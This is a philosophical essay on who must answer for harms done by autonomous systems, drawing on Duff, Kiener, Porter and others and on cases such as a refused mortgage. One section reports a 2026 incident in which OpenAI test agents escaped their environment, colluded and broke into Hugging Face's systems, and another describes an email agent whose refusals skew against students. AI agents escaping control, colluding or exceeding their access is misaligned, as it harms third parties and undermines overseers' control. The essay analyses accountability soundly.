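Duff (2023), in *What's so special about the criminal trial?*, argues that hearing a defendant does more than prevent mistakes. His example is a guilty man whom a court convicts without giving him time or legal help to prepare a defence. The verdict is accurate, but Duff thinks the conviction still wrongs the man, because the court cannot fault him for failing to answer the charge if it gave him no proper opportunity to do so. The argument applies only partly to companies, because a conviction condemns someone, whereas a bank that refuses a loan usually condemns nobody. But the bank does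 judge the applicant's reliability, and she might reasonably object to being judged without a hearing, even if the judgment is correct.

These duties could be a heavy burden on people who have been harmed. In a criminal trial, the state asks the questions and is far stronger than the defendant. With autonomous systems, the person asking is usually the weaker party, and she may be injured or grieving. It would be perverse if a company could escape its duty because a bereaved father shouted at its staff. Duff's requirement is more plausible as a limit on what the father can complain of. If he will not listen to the company's answer, he cannot complain that he never received one. He also does not have to take part. McKenna rejects a duty to confront wrongdoers because it would be too demanding, especially for those who have been wronged.

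### A refused mortgage

Suppose Nadia, a trainee doctor, applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank's program gives each applicant a score out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 60. Nadia scores 52. The bank sends her a letter with her score, the pass mark and the two largest deductions: seven points for a missed credit card payment, and five for moving house four times in four years.

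The letter is a good technical explanation because it accurately describes how the program arrived at 52, and Nadia can follow it. But it was the previous tenant of her flat who missed the payment, and the bank's records confused the two of them. The letter is still accurate, because the program did deduct seven points for a missed payment.

Now suppose that Nadia can also talk to Owen, who works in the bank's lending department and can change its decisions. She tells him that the debt is not hers. He checks with the card company, finds that she is right and restores the seven points. This raises her score to 59, which is still too low for approval.

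Owen then asks Nadia why her form listed three moves when the bank's records show four. She admits she left out a room she had rented for six weeks. He accepts this and defends the remaining deduction by saying that people who move often are more likely to fall behind with their repayments. Nadia doesn't dispute the statistic, but she rejects it as a reason for refusing her. She moved because her training programme sends her to a different hospital every year, and it pays her throughout. Owen finds that nobody at the bank has checked whether the pattern holds for trainee doctors. He withdraws the deduction, which raises her score to 64, and the bank offers her the loan.

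Nadia then asks the bank to stop counting moves that an employer requires, because the same rule will affect other trainees. Owen cannot promise this himself, but his manager agrees to review the rule by June and to write to Nadia with the result.

The letter reports what caused the refusal. Owen also offers Nadia's moves as a good reason for it, so he has to defend that reason to her. When Nadia rejects it, she is disputing what the bank ought to count against people, so even a complete account of how the program works would not have settled their disagreement. An online form for reporting errors could have dealt with the missed payment, but Nadia would still have been one point short, with no way to challenge the rule about moving.

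This is a dialogue because a good objection could change the decision, and it would have been one even if Nadia had failed. If the missed payment had been hers, she would have scored 57 even without the deduction for moving, and Owen could have listened carefully and still refused her. If Owen had lacked the power to change the decision, he could only have restated the letter more politely. On Duff's account, Nadia also had duties. She had to answer Owen's question about the missing address and be open to the possibility that the bank was right.

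The example leaves open who decides whether an answer is good enough. If Nadia could go on rejecting answers until she got the loan, the bank would have to lend to anyone who persisted, but her right to reject its answer would mean little if the bank always made the final decision. Gardner points out that a friend can sometimes require an explanation without having the authority to rule on whether it is adequate, whereas a criminal court can do both. Nadia's position seems closer to the friend's. She is entitled to an answer and to a response to her objections, and an independent body, such as an ombudsman, could settle any remaining disagreement.

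### People who cannot take part

Some people harmed by autonomous systems cannot demand an explanation. If responsibility were only an exchange with the person affected, a company would owe less to someone its car killed than to someone its car bruised. Coeckelbergh avoids this result by allowing others to demand an explanation on behalf of those who cannot. How much a representative can achieve depends on why the person cannot ask.

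The pedestrian whom the Uber car killed in Arizona could not ask why it failed to stop, but her relatives could ask on their own behalf and on hers. They had suffered a loss themselves, and Coeckelbergh counts the families of air crash victims among those to whom people must answer. On her behalf, they could demand an explanation and a safer car, but it is doubtful that they could forgive the company for what it did to her, as opposed to what it did to them. If she had had no relatives, Duff's account would still allow her fellow citizens to call those responsible to answer in court.

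An infant's absence from the dialogue is temporary. The parents of the child whom the robot dog injured can ask on his behalf now, and he may have questions of his own at fifteen. The manufacturer should therefore keep its records, and a settlement with the parents should not prevent him from asking later. The parents may also be poor representatives. If they had ignored a warning to keep the dog away from small children, they would be involved in the harm. That could weaken their standing to blame the manufacturer, but it should not weaken the child's claim to an answer. Somebody else might then have to speak for him.

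People who never learn that a system affected them are the hardest case for the dialogical view. Coeckelbergh notes that someone who asks a bank for credit may not know that AI is involved. If companies had to answer only when someone asked, they could avoid answering by keeping quiet about the system. The duty to answer must therefore include a duty to tell people when a system has affected them. If a company cannot find the people affected, a regulator or a campaign group could question it on their behalf. The regulator or group could challenge the rule about moving house, as Nadia did, but would not know that the missed payment belonged to somebody else.

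English criminal law has a partial substitute for when someone cannot take part in an exchange. As Duff explains, a court may not try a defendant who has become too ill to understand the charge. A jury can still hear the evidence and decide whether he did the act, and the court can then order treatment or supervision. It cannot convict him, because he has had no chance to answer. A similar compromise is available in the cases above, where the absent person is the one who should ask. An inquiry can establish what happened, and the company can pay for care or change its system, without hearing from the person it harmed. She cannot correct or reject what the company says, but the company still has a duty to answer for what happened to her.

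Duff's requirement of reciprocity also applies to representatives. Arizona could question Uber on the dead pedestrian's behalf, but it had also regulated the tests, so it would have to be ready to answer for its own part in her death.

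## Placing responsibility on designers, deployers or users

Uber's car killed the pedestrian in Arizona, but Uber was only one of several parties that might have had to answer for the death. The dialogical view is more useful for deciding who may ask for an answer than who must give one. Most philosophers who write about autonomous systems have instead looked for the designer, deployer or user who is responsible for a harm, and they disagree about what makes that person responsible.

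### Choosing an unpredictable machine

One reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. A father who leaves a learning robot dog alone with a toddler controls that decision, and he knows the dog can surprise people even if he could not have predicted that it would gallop. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can have enough control over the harm it does to be responsible for that harm. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for future machines depends on human choices, not on the technology alone.

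Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, explain how someone can be to blame for a harm because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be too impaired to control his car, but he could have controlled whether he drank before driving. Someone other than the driver can also be to blame, such as a saboteur who tampered with the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a machine's operators, who direct what it does, from its enablers, who include its designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous car has no operator, so nobody is directly responsible when it hits someone. Its enablers may still be indirectly to blame, for example if the engineers were negligent. A company that arranged for a machine to cause harm on its behalf would also be to blame for making that arrangement.

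This works well when the earlier choice was careless. But suppose a rural hospital with no pathologist adopts Matthias's cancer program after thorough trials and warns patients about false alarms. The hospital has knowingly made a good choice to use an unpredictable machine. If a patient then receives a frightening false diagnosis, blaming the hospital for that choice would be unfair, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree that some harms are simply accidents. The hospital also knows only what the program's makers told it about the error rate. If their figure was wrong, the search for who is responsible moves back to them, and perhaps then to whoever supplied the test images.

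### Partners and instruments

Sven Nyholm looks at what people do while the machine is running. As Köhler (2020) explains in *Instrumental Robots*, Nyholm thinks today's machines have supervised agency, meaning that they pursue goals under certain rules while someone with authority over them can stop them or take over. Nyholm regards this as people and machines acting together, and compares it to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The robbery was the adult's idea, and the child carries the gun and does most of the work. The adult would step in if necessary, and is responsible for the robbery because the child cannot be.

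Nyholm reaches the same conclusion about a person who travels in a self-driving car and is ready to take over, and about a company that monitors its cars on the road and keeps updating them to drive the way it wants. The comparison helps explain how someone who does very little can be responsible for what happens.

Köhler accepts these verdicts but denies that the people and the machines are partners. Two friends who go for a walk together act jointly in a way that two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. Supervision is not acting together in this sense, and Köhler argues that current machines lack the capacities for it. He thinks people use such machines as instruments, much as they use animals. If a man trains a dog to snatch handbags, we can blame him without first deciding whether he and the dog acted together.

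On Köhler's simpler account, the same people are responsible. Both accounts become less convincing as people supervise the system less. A passenger asleep in the back of a driverless taxi could perhaps press a stop button, but that matters little if he does not know there is a reason to press it. He is using the taxi to get home, not to hit anyone, so a collision would be a side effect, and whether he is to blame depends on whether he could have foreseen it. Matthias's argument began with the difficulty of foreseeing such outcomes.

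### An abundance of responsible people

Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible, not too few. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed the software of a self-driving car and Dan owns the car. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because both contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against crashes. He takes from Zimmerman the idea that one person's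 responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

Philosophers who disagree about causation will disagree about whether Carol is more or less responsible here than if her software had been enough to cause the crash. Kiener says her degree of responsibility could affect how strong her duty to answer is, or whether to approach her before Dan. It cannot make her half answerable, because a person either is answerable or is not.

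Someone whose system was faulty is not always answerable for a crash. In another version of the case, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings had not. Only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's fault had no effect. An investigator would therefore have to find out whether Dan's settings or Carol's fault made the car speed up before anyone could say whether Carol is answerable.

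Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma. A victim cannot in practice hold hundreds of engineers, testers and officials answerable, but singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. He still considers this an improvement on the gap because it gives people two definite tasks, either making it more feasible to hold many people answerable or finding a fair way to choose among them, such as letting someone volunteer.

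Critics may object that this kind of answerability is not real responsibility, or that it still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies by asking what blame would add once people reliably answer to those they have harmed. If Carol had hidden bad test results, the victim's family would surely want more than an explanation, but Kiener allows blame when an inquiry finds fault. If nobody was at fault, it is harder to say what the family would still lack once Carol and Dan had answered to them.

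Kiener's argument is weaker where it assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI shares a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. This is plausible for Carol, but much less so for the developer in Coeckelbergh's example whose medical software the police later use for surveillance. If she had no duty concerning surveillance, she does not meet Kiener's condition. There may therefore be fewer responsible people than he expects, particularly when software has passed between many people.

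### Closing the gap before anyone is hurt

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further than Kiener and argue that a responsibility gap is impossible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, although no human being can be blamed for it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can only be a reason to do what it is possible to do.
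3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

The argument depends heavily on how a gap is defined. Da Silva defines it partly by strong intuitions about responsibility, and people can have strong intuitions that nothing could satisfy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that many of these intuitions come from a bad comparison. Himmelreich's definition of a gap, for example, requires that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ask why the comparison should be with an adult instead of a young child, who also lacks moral agency and whom nobody blames. This is a fair point about blame, but if a toddler had knocked the boy over instead of the robot dog, the boy's parents might well have asked who was looking after the toddler.

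For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without this ability can still imitate it, for example by slowing down near children. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone, because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her may do terrible harm without having a control gap, because the risk of her driving was morally acceptable.

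A machine's enablers have a duty to prevent or close such gaps, and the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people. They can try to make the machine a moral agent, but this is beyond current technology. They can also give its operators meaningful control, so that the operators understand the machine and can correct it for the right reasons. Otherwise, they can reduce how much control the machine needs. Engineers can add barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage, and regulators can restrict where people use the machine, such as by keeping drones away from built-up areas. The robot dog's manufacturer could cap the dog's speed or sell it only to households without small children.

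This is the most practical of the rival accounts because it aims to prevent the injury, as the child would probably prefer. It is weaker when nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that nobody is to blame in that case, which may be right, but they do not explain what anyone owes the injured person. Most people would expect even the sober driver to stop and speak to the family. People may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and those exposed to it have no special part in the decision.

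### Separating the senses of responsibility

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "responsible" in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, try to separate them by analysing the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The senses of responsibility come largely from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist:

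| Sense | Meaning | Possible application to the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of what happened | The taxi's software, the engineer who wrote it and the company that sent the taxi out |
| Role-responsibility | Having tasks or duties that come with a role | The engineer's duty to test the software and the company's duty of care; the software has only the task of driving |
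| Legal liability | Being open to a legal sanction | The company or an employee |
| Moral responsibility | Being the author of what happened, or open to a moral sanction for it | The company or an employee |

Porter and colleagues suggest a test for causal responsibility from legal theory. Something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. In Kiener's case of a crash in fog, the software and the tyres both count as causes, and nobody has to decide which was more important.

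Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have moral duties or be morally responsible, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. It also cannot have legal duties or be liable, because no legal system recognises it as a person. Institutions can be responsible in all four senses, though Porter and colleagues think that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members.

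The framework includes a way to diagram these relations, which the paper applies to a fictional collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. A diagram can show that an arrangement is unfair, such as when an employee takes all the blame for a failure that was never part of her job. It also helps clarify Kiener's condition for answerability, which combines causal responsibility with a moral duty, a form of role-responsibility. Carol meets this condition without being liable or deserving blame.

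Porter and colleagues deliberately leave out whom an actor is responsible to. They say this is implicit, for example in the duty of care that the company owes to the people its taxis might hit. But a complete diagram of the collision could connect every actor to the accident without connecting any of them to the cyclist. The framework also divides moral responsibility into attributability and accountability, with no separate category for answerability.

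### The person who directs an AI agent

Baum and colleagues do include the person affected in their September 2026 paper. They accept that the main task is to close control gaps, and they ask what this requires of someone who uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps without asking for permission each time. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, the agent would save her no time, but a summary of its overall activity might be too coarse to show what had gone wrong.

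Over a week, the agent declines many meeting requests, each for a sensible reason. But a disproportionate number of the declined requests are from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would have objected to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues propose that an agent's deployer write an agenda before the agent starts. The agenda should state the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She should then inspect what the agent has done and revise the agenda. If the agent cannot follow such an agenda or she cannot inspect its work, she should not deploy it.

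When the refusals come to light, she owes "in the first instance an answer". She might justify them by showing that her other commitments were more urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that the agenda should have treated supervision differently but explaining why she could not reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. She still owes a student an answer even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent refused him.

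Who must answer for a harm depends partly on what went wrong. If the person directing the agent had a reasonable agenda and inspected the agent's work, she must still answer for the harm, but without blame. If she was careless, she may deserve blame as well. If the agent failed to follow a good agenda because of how it was built, its provider must answer. She and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues set aside cases with several agents, several people directing them, or an institution in charge.

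This account comes closest to the dialogical view, but it requires a lot from a busy academic. Baum and colleagues concede that she will fail without good tools and enough time, and that an agenda and a set of logs can create an illusion of control. The student also has a difficulty, because he sees only a refusal and cannot tell whether to complain about the agenda or the software. He would naturally ask the professor.

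### Starting with the person who asks

The student does not need a theory of responsibility before he writes to her. This is the main difference between answerability and rival accounts, which start with the harm and trace its causes.

The cyclist whom the taxi hit can likewise write to the taxi company before anyone knows whether a sensor, the software or a mechanic was at fault. The company might reply that it does not know yet, describe its investigation and promise the results by a certain date. That would be a proper answer for the time being, although nobody should be blamed until the facts are known. The duty to answer gives the company a reason to find them. If the investigation clears the company, it will have answered the cyclist without having been to blame.

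Uncertainty about the cause of the crash limits what the cyclist can demand. In Kiener's example of the backup system, nobody can say whether Carol is answerable for the crash until they know which fault caused it. The cyclist can still ask her whether her fault did. Uncertainty about causes can therefore weaken a duty to answer for the harm more than it weakens a duty to answer questions about one's own part.

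But the cyclist still has to write to somebody. Suppose the taxi company refers her to the software supplier, which refers her to the sensor's manufacturer, which refers her back to the taxi company. Someone then has to decide who must answer. They could choose the company that put the taxi on the road, the people supervising it, everyone who contributed to the crash and had a duty to prevent it, or whoever allowed the risk to become too high. Each option corresponds to one of the rival accounts discussed earlier. A critic could conclude that we can use answerability to work out what responsible people owe, but still need another account to identify them.

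The critic is largely right. Even the stricter version of wide answerability requires that the person who answers already had a responsibility to take care, which Porter and colleagues would call a role-responsibility. The dialogical view needs an account of roles, and its defenders can take one from rival views.

Dialogical answerability needs only a rougher account of responsibility than a theory of blame would, however. Blaming the wrong person is a serious injustice, but asking the wrong company to speak first may only waste some of its time. A sensible rule would be to start with the deployer, because it had a duty of care and the cyclist can usually find it. The deployer would then have to get answers from its suppliers instead of sending her to them. This makes Kiener's dilemma less severe, because the company chosen to speak first need not bear all the blame. If the answer includes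 compensation, a mistake costs more, though the deployer could try to recover the money from the supplier at fault.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents were in unauthorised contact with one another. According to California's later complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). OpenAI said that no human had directed the agents' actions.

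At first, Hugging Face did not know whom to ask about the attack on its systems. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face was owed an answer whether or not it knew why the agents had attacked, but until then it could not press its claim because it did not know whose agents they were.

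Once the agents' origin was known, responsibility fell on OpenAI under all the rival accounts, as it had built the agents and was running the test. We therefore cannot use this case to decide how to divide responsibility between a designer and a separate deployer. It is more useful for testing the reasons behind each account.

The argument from choice fits this incident well. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. It also called the incident unprecedented, but an unprecedented incident can still be foreseeable. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

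Nyholm's account fits this case less well because the adult robber and the child in his example share a plan, whereas OpenAI had no plan to enter Hugging Face and did not notice in time to stop the agents. Köhler's comparison with animals fits better, though OpenAI is more like a handler whose dog has got loose than one who has set a dog on someone.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's concept of a control gap describes the failure best. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, there was a control gap whether or not any of those agents hurt anyone, and OpenAI would have been failing in its duty even if Hugging Face had never been attacked. But this does not settle what OpenAI owed Hugging Face after the attack.

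Kiener's condition would probably include the engineers who built the test environment, the staff who ran the test and the executives who oversaw them. It might also include the maker of outside software whose unknown flaw helped the agents escape. More surprisingly, it might include Hugging Face, which had a duty to protect what its users stored and whose security weaknesses contributed to the break-in. That seems right, because a company that has been attacked can still owe its customers an explanation of how the attacker got in. Baum and colleagues help less here, since they leave aside cases with many agents and cases in which an institution directs them.

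The framework of Porter and colleagues distinguishes causing an event from being liable for it. The agents were among the causes of the break-in, but that does not make them liable. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the law was unclear about whether the agents counted as entities in their own right or as an extension of OpenAI. For Porter and colleagues, an AI system cannot be liable, so any liability would have to fall on people or companies.

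OpenAI owed answers to several groups, and Hugging Face received the fullest. OpenAI explained what it had found, investigated the attack jointly with the company and contributed to Hugging Face's own review. It also tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models for cyber defence. OpenAI thanked Hugging Face in its July statement but did not apologise. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. This removed one reason for resentment, but Hugging Face was still entitled to an explanation. It could check what OpenAI told it against its own records of the attack, so the exchange was closer to a dialogue than anything OpenAI offered the public.

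OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on other online services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Without that notice, the owners might never have known there was anything to ask about.

The public had to wait longer for an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying that the investigation was continuing. OpenAI promised a technical report and published one on 26 August. In an accompanying statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said that an internal research model had been mainly responsible for driving the incident. That describes the model's causal role, but OpenAI could not discharge its own duty to answer by naming the model.

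On the same day, the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The report gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that did not come from OpenAI alone, but the investigation was too brief to settle everything. The Decoder reported that METR wanted fuller investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Without those findings, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI's reforms are adequate.

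Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was not among them, but he served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

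Bonta also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the wrongdoing because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This objection resembles one half of Kiener's dilemma. It would have some force if California were blaming OpenAI for the general difficulty of controlling AI agents, but it has much less against questions about this break-in, since the agents belonged to OpenAI.

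The Los Angeles Times noted that investment in AI had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. On Duff's view of reciprocity, if California questions OpenAI on the public's behalf, it should be ready to explain how it oversaw an industry it was profiting from.

As of 17 November 2026, the day after California filed the lawsuit, no court had ruled on its allegations. The complaint names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows for 100 others whom the state has not yet identified. California has chosen to make the institution answer first, but it can still ask individuals to answer.

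## Why someone can owe an answer without fault or control

An employee questioned by California about the break-in might truthfully say that she didn't foresee it and couldn't have stopped it. An engineer who worked on the robot dog might say the same, because she did not program the gallop and never saw it in her tests. Matthias would conclude that neither is responsible. Kiener thinks each can still be answerable if she contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. But if she did everything that duty required, it is unclear why she should still owe an answer.

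To explain why someone can owe an answer without fault or control, Vallor and Vierkant look at what holding people responsible does for them over time. Other philosophers think that a person can, and sometimes should, take responsibility for a harm that was not her fault.

### What people know and control

The argument that Vallor and Vierkant give starts with people, not machines:

1. People often lack the knowledge and control of their own acts that traditional theories require of a responsible agent.
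2. We are still right to hold them responsible for many of those acts.
3. So something other than knowledge and control must justify holding people responsible, and the best candidate is that it makes them more responsive to moral reasons.
4. New ways of holding people responsible for what autonomous systems do are justified too, if they have the same effect.
5. They can have that effect even when nobody foresaw or controlled what the system did, so a person can owe an answer without having been at fault.

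Support for the first premise comes from cognitive science. Research made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rely on rules of thumb, such as giving more weight to what they have seen recently or often. Stereotypes, hunger and tiredness also affect people's choices without their noticing.

Vallor and Vierkant add a list of experiments on subliminal priming from a 2022 review by Mudrik and colleagues. In these experiments, researchers show people a word or picture too briefly for them to notice it, then check whether it changes their behavior. National flags led participants to vote for more centrist parties, and words about helping others increased donations by socially oriented participants. Disgusted faces lowered participants' moral ratings of utilitarian decisions. Faces that looked straight at participants affected how they played the prisoner's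 dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate.

These findings are the weakest part of the evidence. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether they replicate and whether they matter outside the laboratory, and several well-known priming results have failed to replicate. Even a reliable effect would not prove much about an individual. If flags shift a group's votes slightly, most members may still have voted as they intended.

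The argument does not need these experiments, because ordinary mistakes support the premise well enough. Suppose an experienced nurse reads a vial's label correctly but then picks up the vial next to it. She was rested and followed the procedure, and she cannot say afterwards why her hand went to the wrong one. Her patient would still expect her to answer for the mistake.

A defender of the traditional conditions could reply that the nurse normally controls what she picks up, and that we hold her responsible because of that general competence. Nobody may have comparable competence over a machine that keeps learning. This difference is real, and Vallor and Vierkant do not show that people are as ignorant of themselves as an engineer is of what her machine will do. But they need to show only that a person can be answerable for an act without having known about or controlled that particular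 act, and the nurse's mistake shows this.

### Building better agents

The third step comes from the agency cultivation view, held by Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer. On this view, the practice of holding people responsible is justified because it makes them more responsive to moral reasons. Traditional theories focus on which capacities a responsible person possesses. Vallor and Vierkant think this makes responsibility look too much like lactose intolerance, which a person simply has. They compare it instead to mountain biking, a skill that people lose if they stop practising.

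McGeer argues that nobody can maintain this skill alone, because the norms it involves are shared and keep changing. People learn what those norms require by noticing how others respond to what they do. Suppose a new manager sends emails at midnight, not realising that her staff feel obliged to answer them. She learns this when one of them complains. If she takes the complaint well, she may later notice that she is also pressing people to work through their holidays. The complaint was fair even though she had not known how her emails affected her staff, and it helped her get better at noticing such effects.

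McGeer calls this process proleptic, meaning that people treat someone as having a capacity partly to help her develop it. Parents do this when they thank a toddler for sharing a toy that he was about to drop anyway. Vargas extends the idea to a whole society and calls the result a moral ecology, the social surroundings and practices that sustain or weaken people's capacity to act responsibly. The aim is enough responsible conduct for people to trust one another, which does not require any individual to become perfectly responsible. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that people may keep holding one another responsible as long as they have social support and are not "helpless to improve".

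The robot dog's engineer could improve in this way. Suppose she receives the parents' letter and explains why the dog learned to gallop. They reply that their son ran towards it because it was galloping, as he would have run to a puppy. Her tests had included children who stood still and children who ran away, but none who ran towards the dog. She adds a test for this, and when she designs her next toy, she starts by asking how a delighted child might behave around it. She was not at fault, but she has become better at seeing whom her work could hurt.

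She might have learned the same thing from an accident report, but the parents can also respond to her answer. If she proposes a warning label, they can tell her that their son is two and cannot read, and that he found the dog in a neighbour's garden. How much such exchanges improve people, compared with good reports, is a factual question. Vallor and Vierkant accept that new practices for autonomous systems are justified only if they make people more responsible over time. They cite no practice that has already done this, so for now their argument gives companies a reason to try such practices.

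### Tigard's denial of the gap

Daniel Tigard also starts from the fact that people hold one another responsible despite their failings, but he concludes that there is no responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he disagrees both with pessimists who would scale back or halt autonomous systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace responsibility for the boy's injury to the manufacturer or the dog's owners, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the dog is not a fitting target of blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand a target.

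This is a good reason to stop looking for someone to blame when nobody deserves it. But the parents may instead want an explanation and a safer toy, and Tigard does not think they would be wrong to want them. As Vallor and Vierkant report, he points out that we already hold people accountable for the unpredictable behaviour of dogs that bite, and that we can demand that a machine do better in future. In his paper on technological answerability, Tigard adds that when someone cannot hear and respond to a demand, other people adjust how they deal with that person.

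The disagreement is about what entitles people to demand answers. Tigard observes that hidden biases often prevent adults from giving adequate reasons for their decisions, and that this has never stopped others from demanding answers. Vallor and Vierkant reply that many of the scholars who study these biases find the demands troubling for that reason, and that some doubt anyone is a responsible agent at all. The fact that people keep demanding answers does not show that anyone owes them, just as a village that had always fined the relatives of thieves could not justify the fines by pointing to the custom.

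Tigard's view is closer to agency cultivation than this criticism suggests. In a passage that Vallor and Vierkant quote, he writes that people often hold others to account to help them learn from their mistakes. Vallor and Vierkant add a standard that a practice can fail. If a company had answered complaints for ten years without its staff becoming more responsible, they would have to say that the company should change how it answers.

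### The wrong kind of reason

Improving people may be the wrong kind of reason for holding them responsible. Suppose a company made its engineers more careful by drawing lots after every accident and publicly shaming the loser. The loser could still complain that she had done nothing to warrant it. Critics made a similar complaint about older theories that defended praise and blame as ways of regulating behaviour. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, explains that Vargas and McGeer avoid this complaint by giving praise and blame a different aim, which is to make people more sensitive to moral reasons.

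That aim rules out the lottery. Engineers afraid of losing it would learn to fear accidents, but the loser would learn nothing about what she had overlooked, because she might have overlooked nothing. Someone can learn a moral reason from a complaint only if it concerns something she did or was in charge of.

Another objection to Vargas's theory is that it has a "justification gap", because the benefits of a practice may not justify applying it to a particular person. For example, if the robot dog's engineer retires on Friday and will never design anything again, answering the parents' letter on Thursday will not make her a better engineer.

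The usual reply is that the reasons for having a practice can differ from the reasons people follow within it. Promising is useful because it lets people rely on one another. But someone who promised to water her neighbour's plants should do it because she promised, without first working out whether breaking the promise would weaken the practice. Similarly, the engineer should answer the parents because she was in charge of testing the toy, even if the practice of answering exists because it usually improves people.

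This reply deals with the retiring engineer, but a harder case is a manufacturer so badly run that nothing it hears changes what it does. It would be strange if this manufacturer owed the boy less than a company that could learn from him. A defender of agency cultivation can again appeal to the general practice, but then the boy's claim depends on whether other companies can learn. His parents would more naturally say that the manufacturer owes them an answer because it had a duty to sell safe toys and its toy hurt their son. Agency cultivation justifies the general practice better than it explains their particular claim.

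### Blame that teaches only compliance

Gogoshin doubts that blame makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine, without thinking about whom she might hit. Someone who often faces blame may come to care more about avoiding it than about avoiding harm. Gogoshin cites psychological research in which blame and praise weakened moral motivation, and Hanna Pickard's finding that people who misuse drugs recover better when others treat them as responsible without blaming them. Gogoshin thinks defenders of agency cultivation imagine an ideal exchange, in which a person with sound moral views gives the right amount of criticism to someone who is disposed to take it well.

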